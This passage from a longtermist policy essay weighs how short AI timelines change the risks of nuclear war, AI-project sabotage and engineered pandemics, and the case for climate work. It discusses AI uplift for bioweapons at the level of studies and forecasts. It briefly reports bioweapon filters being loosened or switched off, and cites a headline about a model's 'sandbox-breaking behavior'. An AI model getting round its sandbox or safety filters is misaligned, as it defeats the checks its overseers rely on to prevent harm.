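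Cotton-Barratt argues that AI could create this problem on a very large scale. States mostly keep their commitments because others can punish them later if they don't. A state that got far enough ahead in AI might take effective control of the world and face no punishment, so a state that was falling behind might see no better option than to start a war while it still could. The leader might also have a motive to attack if new technology favoured attackers and a weaker rival was close to developing something destructive.

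Whether a preventive attack is worthwhile depends heavily on how much damage the war would do. If a nuclear war would do 60 units of damage to each side, attacking now is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the weaker state does better to give in. A preventive nuclear war makes sense only to leaders who think losing their sovereignty is about as bad as losing their cities, or who believe a limited attack would stop the rival with much less damage.

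States may also fight because they have private information about their own strength and good reasons to misrepresent it. If both sides think they would win, no settlement will satisfy both. Faster research would probably give governments more secrets, and more valuable ones. A government might also be unable to prove that it had a new weapon without giving its rivals the chance to study it and respond.

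An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares this with the first Soviet atomic test. American and British aircraft carrying filters collected radioactive particles after the explosion, but some senior American officials still did not believe the result. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting that a rival has built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

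Experts disagree about whether a slower race would help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments don't know what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries that compete fiercely cut corners on safety and security. Short AI timelines would shorten the dangerous period if Kreps is right, but make each year of it worse if Brundage is. Neither has much evidence from comparable races, but Brundage says commercial rivals already cut corners, whereas the openness Kreps hopes for seems unlikely between governments that each expect to win.

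In principle, states could also fight over something they cannot divide, such as a holy site. Cotton-Barratt suggests this could happen with AI if one side opposed anyone building powerful AI at all, or refused to tolerate systems that can suffer. Fearon thought indivisible stakes rarely explain wars, since governments can usually trade concessions on other issues. Delaney agrees, and adds that they could draw lots.

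Finally, leaders make mistakes, and some have interests that differ from their country's. During a takeoff they would have to judge weapons and strategies that did not exist a year earlier, often under severe stress. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without human supporters would have less reason to fear that a war would anger them. Elected leaders might stop expecting the next election to decide their future. National pride could make all of this worse by ruling out agreements that hand some sovereignty to an international body, even those that would leave everyone better off.

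Cotton-Barratt recommends explaining the strategic situation to decision-makers and reaching an early agreement on how to share the power that comes from AI. Sharing only the material benefits might not be enough, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. He also hopes that AI will eventually help inspect weapons and negotiate treaties, but he expects the danger to rise before governments trust such tools.

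Explaining the situation could backfire, though. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging whether AGI would tempt states into preventive war. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they found that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Persuading a president that superintelligence will decide the balance of power might make him more careful, or it might give him a reason to attack.

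The argument for a higher hazard is therefore coherent but theoretical, since no state has gone to war to stop a rival's AI. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, when one state briefly had the kind of advantage that people now expect from AI. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests note that the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the world, and they credit ethical, political and normative constraints. We can't infer from one case how often such restraint would hold, but the case is evidence against treating preventive war as the normal result of a large lead.

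### Whether AI would defeat nuclear deterrence

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Lawfare, 2025), Goldstein and Salib argue that AGI matters strategically mainly because of its possible effect on nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AGI leaves that ability intact, the country that wins the AGI race will not rule the world, because it still can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It could win more proxy wars, and might start more of them, without greatly increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. But if AGI threatens the ability to retaliate, everyone is in danger no matter who wins the race.

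In the second case, the danger would begin before any country lost its arsenal. A government that feared a disarming attack might let more officers order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib warn that each of these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

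Fearon thinks that AGI probably won't defeat deterrence. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, using thousands of components that it could never test together. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that even a 95% effective first strike would not be enough. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, it would leave 30.

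The record so far supports Fearon's view that nuclear states adapt. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because it worried about American ones. AI could help states hide weapons as well as find them. In the Modern War Institute essay's scenario, fleets of underwater drones imitate the signature of a missile submarine, so an attacker wouldn't know which one to hit.

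But short AI timelines may not leave governments enough time to adapt. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before governments respond. Fearon also admits that trying to restore a secure second strike would create new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. In that case, the risk would rise mainly during a few weeks of crisis, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis.

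Before the current race began, Aird and Aldred reached a similar but vaguer judgement in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*. They rated advances in AI medium to high in both likelihood and possible effect on nuclear danger, but called these ratings quick, rough guesses and did not try to work out whether nuclear risk would rise overall.

### Threats to sabotage rival AI projects

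A state that would never start a nuclear war to stop a rival's AI might still cut the rival's power cables. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence based on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

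Sabotage would probably escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, the threat alone would lead governments to restrain their own companies.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims about a race that the United States is leading:

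1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI down in the way Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Delaney doesn't estimate how likely that confrontation would be to become nuclear. If the chance were one in ten, it would add 1.7 percentage points to the probability of nuclear war, more than three years of risk at Aldred's hazard rate.

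His estimates are personal judgements, and multiplying them treats the claims as more independent than they are. He points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Still, the estimates show how a system meant to prevent a dangerous race could become one of the main routes to war.

Most criticisms of MAIM concern how much governments would know about each other's projects. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves continuously, and a government could add computing power in steps so small that its rival never has a clear moment to act. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if NATO countries never did so. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that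 reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes, and vague threats don't solve this. A state that can't see its rival's progress may attack too early or miss the project altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more hopeful, because governments could deliberately make their projects easier to see and sabotage.

However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable". Better security would then make war more likely. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies and should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. But companies also need security against criminals and against thieves who might copy a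 dangerous model, and they are unlikely to stay vulnerable to preserve strategic stability.

The opposite approach is to make attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike steadied the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience removes the temptation to try a small attack, but it doesn't reassure a government that believes its rival's success would destroy it, and such a government might consider a larger attack instead.

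In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical choice is whether to manage those threats. Their argument is a good reason to set up communication channels and agree on limits. It's a weaker reason to expect stability, since a state may be strongly tempted to sabotage its rival without having a reliable way to keep the conflict from escalating.

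Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because that conflict had already begun, the attacks aren't evidence of whether a government would start a war over AI.

### What a nuclear war would do to AI development

A nuclear war would probably delay AI, possibly for a long time. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A war over Taiwan could interrupt most of the chip supply even if no American data centre were damaged. The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey gave a median 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, so an invasion is one of the more likely ways for a nuclear crisis to begin.

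Rebuilding the chip industry would require highly specialised tools, chemicals and spare parts from many countries, as well as staff with years of experience. AI data centres also use enormous amounts of electricity, which a damaged country would need for water, hospitals and food. According to Delaney, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics widely enough to set American AI back by years. These arguments make it plausible that AI would suffer more than the economy as a whole, because it depends on some of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

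Some people might conclude that a war would give humanity time to make AI safe. Cotton-Barratt considers this idea and gives four reasons for doubting it:

- The war would leave far more than a handful of survivors.
- It would set the world economy back considerably but would not erase most technological progress.
- The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile.
- They would have stronger incentives to rush towards powerful AI and would put less effort into caution or a pause.

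The first two suggest that the delay would end, and the last two suggest that people would use it badly. Cotton-Barratt states them briefly, as judgements about what is more likely, and gives no data. They are stronger on some points than on others.

The claim that knowledge would survive is very plausible. Research papers, software and trained models exist in many places, and countries outside the war would still have chips. But people can know how to build a chip factory without having the means to do it, and Cotton-Barratt says little about industrial capacity. If recovery took thirty years, his third and fourth reasons would have to hold for that long, and fear of an old enemy can fade in that time.

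Some historical evidence suggests that frightened governments rush. During the Second World War, governments built early electronic computers and the first atomic bombs, even though the war ruined much of European industry. The United States did much of this work in factories that no enemy could reach, an advantage it might not have in a nuclear war. After the war, the American and Soviet governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, despite having seen the destruction of Hiroshima. They cooperated more after the Cuban missile crisis, setting up a hotline and signing a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year, but that crisis had ended without a war, and neither side had millions of deaths to avenge.

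A war would cause an unplanned pause in AI development. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown in AI would reduce the danger of war, but a temporary pause could make things worse if progress afterwards was more explosive, or if some states continued in secret. A pause is useful if governments spend the time agreeing on the strategic situation, which would be harder after a war because they would have strong reasons to distrust each other.

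A war could also change the values that shape later AI. Governments would probably take emergency control of the remaining chips and electricity, and armies would be among the first users. If such a regime built transformative AI, it might use the AI to stay in power permanently. But the survivors could also have better values. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after 1945, but the powers occupying them wanted this, and nobody knows who would have such influence after a nuclear war. There is no direct evidence for this effect on AI, and it is uncertain whether the values would be better or worse.

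### How much the effect on AI could matter

The earlier model counts a nuclear war as harmful to the long-term future only if it ruins humanity's prospects directly, with probability *c*. It then gives the survivors the same chance of an AI catastrophe, *d*, as if there had been no war. Let *d*′ be the chance of an AI catastrophe after a war. The share of the long-term future that the war destroys is then

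(1 − *d*) − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*′).

The table uses Ord's figures of 2% for *c* and 20% for *d*. It leaves out the people the war would kill and everything else that happens before the transition.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe after the war (*d*′) | Share of the long-term future lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | −8.2% (a gain) |
| 15% | −3.3% (a gain) |
| 18.4% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 11.4% |

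If the war leaves the risk from AI unchanged, the expected loss is 1.6% of the value of the long-term future. If the war raises that risk from 20% to 30%, the expected loss is 11.4%, about seven times as much. With Ord's figures, a longtermist's reasons for preventing nuclear war could therefore depend more on how the war would affect the risk from AI than on the chance that the war would destroy civilisation by itself.

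This also narrows the gap between nuclear and AI work. In the earlier table, removing a tenth of the nuclear risk over five years was worth 40 units, against about 20,000 for removing a tenth of the AI risk. With a tenfold hazard and a *d*′ of 30%, the nuclear figure rises to about 2,600 and the AI figure to about 22,000. AI work is still worth more per unit of risk removed, but less than nine times as much, down from 500 times.

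By the same formula, a war that delayed AI would cancel out its whole long-term loss if the delay reduced the later risk from AI by just 1.6 percentage points, and a bigger reduction would make the war look beneficial on this very narrow measure. Ten more years of safety research might well achieve that in peacetime. But safety researchers rely on the same computers, universities and electricity as everyone else, so a war would disrupt their work too. It is hard to see why it would spare safety research while holding back everything that makes AI dangerous. An agreed slowdown would be a better way to gain time, because a war would kill people and leave the survivors hostile to each other.

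The best estimate is probably that a war would raise the later risk from AI, mainly because of the hostility it would leave behind. But nobody has measured this effect, and *d*′ can't be estimated to within two percentage points. A longtermist who relies on the effect to justify nuclear work should treat it as a plausible but very uncertain added benefit. A donor who cares about people alive now doesn't need to settle this question.

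### What COVID-19 can tell us

A pandemic leaves chip factories and power stations standing, so it would affect AI mainly through workers, trade and politics. AI may make pandemics more likely by helping people create dangerous pathogens. COVID-19 is the only recent test of how a pandemic affects a modern chip industry.

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the supply of chips, but the leading AI companies kept working. Early in 2020, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled orders, while people working from home bought more computers and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered, chipmakers had already sold their capacity to other customers, and the shortage lasted for years. Even so, OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, within months of the first lockdowns, and investment in AI rose sharply in 2021. Low interest rates and the shift to working online both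 contributed to that rise, so the pandemic may have sped AI up slightly.

Its effect on international cooperation was worse. Governments banned exports of masks and medical equipment, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. American and Chinese leaders blamed each other for the outbreak. In July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, although it reversed the decision the following January. Chinese scientists did publish the virus's genome early, and most countries adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025. But the agreement came more than five years after the outbreak, so if transformative AI had been five years away when the outbreak began, it would have arrived first.

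Covid vaccine approvals suggest that in a global emergency some frightened governments drop important safeguards, while others find ways to move faster and keep them. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 before completing large trials. American and European regulators required them, but let companies run trial stages in parallel and start manufacturing before the results were in. Those regulators had decades of experience and clear legal powers, and AI regulators have much less of both.

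COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population. A pandemic that killed 20% could close chip factories for lack of staff, cut off their suppliers and leave power grids without enough engineers. Its effect on AI might then be closer to that of a nuclear war than to that of COVID-19. This is an inference from how the industry works, as no pandemic since the invention of the microchip has been nearly that deadly.

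## Engineered pandemics: a risk that may peak before transformative AI

The progress that brings transformative AI closer may also directly raise the risk of an engineered pandemic. A model that helps a student with a failed experiment could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. AI will help defenders too, but vaccines have to be manufactured and masks stockpiled, so attackers might benefit years before anyone has adequate protection. The risk would then rise before falling as defences caught up, and transformative AI might arrive near the peak.

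### A hazard that rises and then falls

Let *h*₀ be today's annual hazard, *a* the factor by which AI multiplies it, and *b* the share of the resulting hazard that new defences remove. The hazard in a later year is then *h*₀ · *a* · (1 − *b*). If AI makes an epidemic five times as likely and defences remove 80% of the hazard, it returns to today's level. The hazard peaks before then if *a* grows quickly at first and *b* rises later.

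Suppose the hazard starts at 0.3% a year, climbs to 1.5% in the fifth year, and then falls by 0.2 percentage points a year until it reaches 0.1%.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual hazard | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The 0.3% and 1.5% are expert forecasts for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The dates and the shape of the curve are illustrative. The next table gives the chance of at least one such epidemic under three assumptions.

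| Exposure window | Constant 0.3% | Peak in year 5 | Rise to 1.5%, no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 15 years | 4.4% | 9.3% | 17.8% |

As in the nuclear case, a higher hazard can offset a shorter window. Five years on the rising curve carry as much risk as 15 years at the constant rate.

As the last column shows, the hazard may not fall by itself. If defences never catch up, the danger lasts until transformative AI ends it, and a longer wait makes the total risk much higher.

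### What the laboratory trial found

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the ordinary internet, while the others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

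The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, 21 were also reached by more people in the AI group than in the group without it.

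Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely for these models and users.

The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also made the task easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, but harder by allowing only eight weeks and no help from experts.

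SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI systems for biological risk, and the RAND Corporation later studied the participants' chat logs. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, which often correct the factual mistakes of older ones even if chatbots may never be able to teach hands-on skill. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

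Written tests suggest far greater ability. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that go wrong, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using models scored 28%, about half what the models scored alone. Better software or more practice might close the gap between what models can do alone and what beginners can do with them, but we can't tell how soon from either the test or the trial.

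### What the developers have reported

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, similarly reports that several leading companies judged that their models, without safeguards, *may* be able to help a novice. These judgments are a good reason for precautions, but they do not show how much the risk has risen.

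The thresholds behind these decisions are also hard to interpret. For a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold at a fivefold improvement over a control group. The control group scored 25%, so, as *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* points out, the people with AI would have needed to score 125%. They could have reached the threshold only if the scale went above 100%.

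In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In the company's tests, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams of experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have reversed it. Anthropic was also judging its own model against a threshold it can change, and which it had revised three months earlier, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

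These tests show that AI saves experts a good deal of time, and experts may be the more immediate worry. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* says there were five cases and that the users hid which country they were in. The cases suggest that skilled people want this kind of help, but they don't show that it would have got them a weapon.

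### Forecasts of the annual risk

Turning any of this into an annual hazard takes judgement, and the most detailed attempts are surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and repeated it with 65 of them after they learned the result of the laboratory trial. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead models attacks by lone individuals.

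| Source | Annual risk before the assumed change | Assumed change | Annual risk after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | A repeat of the trial finds a fivefold benefit from AI | 0.7% |
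| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.1% | AI enables a further 10% of science undergraduates to make a comparable virus, and helps with planning | 0.6% |

The first row looks alarming because its condition has already been met. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies a current risk of 1.5% a year.

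That reading is probably wrong. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the panel learned the trial's result. The two surveys asked different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, but the second suggests that forecasters do not treat a high test score as proof of a fivefold rise in danger.

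Individual forecasts also varied enormously around the medians. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Progress on the test was much faster than they expected, but only 5% of the AI group in the trial succeeded, when they had expected 27%. They now predict that 7% would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the hazard would rise much more gradually than in the illustrative curve.

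As with nuclear war, a few years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 97% chance of two years without one.

### Which defences would be ready in time

On the peaked curve, a defence that takes two years to start working is in place for 80% of the danger in a five-year window, and one that takes four years is in place for a third of it. A defence that takes seven years misses that window. Over 15 years, it would be in place for 29% of the danger, compared with 53% if the hazard were constant, because it arrives after the peak.

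In **DNA-synthesis screening**, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and orders. Its history shows how slowly even a fairly simple defence can spread. Private companies developed the software in the mid-2000s, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, but the US government did not require its use until November 2026. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only researchers who receive federal money. NTI, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, says that a future administration could revise the policy and calls for a law that covers every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for legislation, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening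 and Recordkeeping* (2026). Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that suppliers elsewhere may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Sentinel Bio, which funds much of this work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, which would be in time for a five-year window (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). But in the same document, its staff admit that advances in AI could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. The defence closest to completion might therefore weaken just when the risk is highest.

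Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her comments appear in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new policy.

**Protective-equipment stockpiles** could be ready sooner than anything else on the list. Reusable respirators already exist and filter unknown airborne pathogens as well as known ones. A government could probably buy enough for its essential workers within a year or two. Maintaining the stockpile is harder. The United States used up much of its mask reserve in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced it when COVID-19 arrived.

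**Pathogen surveillance** is partly in place. Many countries began testing wastewater for COVID-19 within a year or two of the outbreak, but most such programmes look for known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new one, but this is still mostly at the pilot stage. Early detection is useful only if somebody acts on it, so its value depends on the other defences.

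Hospitals have used germicidal ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling against tuberculosis for decades. A newer form, far-UVC, may be safe to shine directly on people, but researchers are still studying its long-term effects, the ozone it produces and how many infections it prevents in ordinary buildings. Even if the results are good, owners will have to pay for lamps in a very large number of offices, schools and stations.

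**Vaccine platforms**, such as the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, let companies start from a tested design and change only the part specific to the new pathogen. Moderna began human trials about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine after about 11 months. Governments and drug companies have since adopted a goal of cutting that to 100 days. This would require spare factories and trial plans prepared in advance. Even then, developers might miss the goal for an unfamiliar pathogen, and HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

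The table gives rough judgements based on how far each technology has got.

| Defence | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Most suppliers, if current plans succeed | Nearly all suppliers, if screening still works | AI may erode it |
| Equipment stockpiles | Ready | Ready, if governments replace old stock | Does little for people without equipment |
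| Pathogen surveillance | Ready for known pathogens, patchy for new ones | Probably ready for both | Needs a fast response |
| Germicidal ultraviolet light | Hospitals and some other priority buildings | Many public buildings | Cost, and limited evidence outside hospitals |
| Vaccine platforms | Less than a year for familiar types of virus | Perhaps about 100 days | Trials and manufacturing |

Someone who expects transformative AI in five years should therefore favour stockpiles and screening, and fund ultraviolet light mainly for the buildings where it would matter most. If they expect it in 15 years, large-scale installation becomes a reasonable investment, though it is still better to start sooner.

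It makes sense to defer some of the vaccine research, but not stockpiles or laws. War on the Rocks argues that AI tools can alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch, so defence depends mainly on being able to counter viruses we already know. That is a reason to start now on vaccines and treatments for known types of virus. Respirators are a hedge in case this view is wrong.

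### The case against giving pandemics priority

A longtermist may accept all of this and still object that hardly any pandemic could end humanity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates the rise in risk it estimates with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. That would be a terrible disaster, but extinction would kill several thousand times as many people.

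Estimates of the extreme risk differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that also covered nuclear war and AI, the median superforecaster put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% and extinction at 0.01%. The median biorisk expert put them at 3% and 1%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts' medians imply that about one catastrophe in three would lead to extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over a century.

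The table below uses the model from the nuclear case to compare the value of removing a tenth of the pandemic risk with that of removing a tenth of the AI risk. The future is again worth one million units, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is again 20%. All of the pandemic risk is assumed to fall before transformative AI arrives, which is the timing most favorable to pandemic work.

| Existential risk from engineered pandemics | Pandemic work | AI work | AI work relative to pandemic work |
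|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (superforecasters) | 8 | 19,998 | 2,500 times |
| 1% (biorisk experts) | 800 | 19,800 | 25 times |
| One in 30 (Ord) | 2,667 | 19,333 | 7 times |

AI work is worth more than pandemic work in every row, even though the timing of the peak is nearly as favourable to pandemic work as it could be. The peak makes biodefence urgent, but that urgency can't make up for the low chance that a pandemic would cause extinction.

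The ranking could still change if pandemic risk is easier to reduce than AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening would together cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of about two-thirds. If these measures cut existential risk from pandemics by the same proportion, they would be worth about 18,000 units on Ord's estimate, almost as much as removing a tenth of the AI risk. They may cut it by less, though, because the people capable of causing extinction are probably also the hardest to stop with filters and customer checks.

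Sceptics also argue that there is no proven rise in danger to defend against. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, says that chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on present risk, according to enikos.gr's account of a *New York Times* analysis. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, and that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the skills and resources. The trial supports the sceptics on beginners using mid-2025 chatbots. But stockpiles, surveillance and vaccines would also help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, so the case for them doesn't depend on AI having made attacks easier.

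The most practical objection is that safeguards on the models may be a cheaper way to reduce the risk. Only a few companies make the most capable systems, and they can add a filter in weeks, whereas screening has taken two decades. The companies also pay for the filters, so donors don't have to.

Filters block legitimate biologists, and they are not always running. Anthropic has loosened its own twice in four months. It cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) and by a further 40% in November. The company says the November version is as robust as the one before it (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic also ran without its bioweapon classifiers for 11 months for one group of contractors, who exchanged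 133 million messages with its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

A bigger problem is that the experts who predicted a fall to 0.4% were asked to assume that frontier models would have to be proprietary. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can download these and run the model without the developer's filters. As published models improve, filters on proprietary models will protect against less and less of the danger. Filters are a cheap way to delay the rise in the hazard. This leaves more time to put physical defences in place, but those defences are still needed.

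Very few people work on those defences, too. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on one part of their plan for 2030, securing the machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. For a donor comparing what the next dollar would do in each field, such a shortage of people could outweigh the sevenfold difference in Ord's figures, although it would have to matter enormously to outweigh the 2,500-fold difference in the superforecasters'.

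## Climate change: work whose benefits come late

A cut in greenhouse gas emissions takes decades to do most of its good, whereas a stockpile of respirators can protect people within a year or two. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so one year's cut changes the total only slightly, and most of the damage it prevents would occur in the second half of the century. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, concluded that even the difference between very low and very high emissions would take around 20 years to show clearly in global temperatures. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, almost all the benefits of today's emissions work will come afterwards.

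Few researchers expect climate change to end humanity. In *The Precipice*, Ord put its existential risk at about one in a thousand over the next century, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. A longtermist who accepts that figure will usually prefer AI work, however long AI timelines are. But many donors fund climate work to protect people from heat, floods and crop failures, and they still need to know whether short timelines should change what they fund.

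### Discounting late benefits

Suppose a project would do *b*(*t*) units of good in year *t* in a world without transformative AI, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that transformative AI has arrived by then. The benefit counts in full if AI hasn't arrived, and keeps only a fraction *k* of its value if it has. Adding up the years, the project is worth

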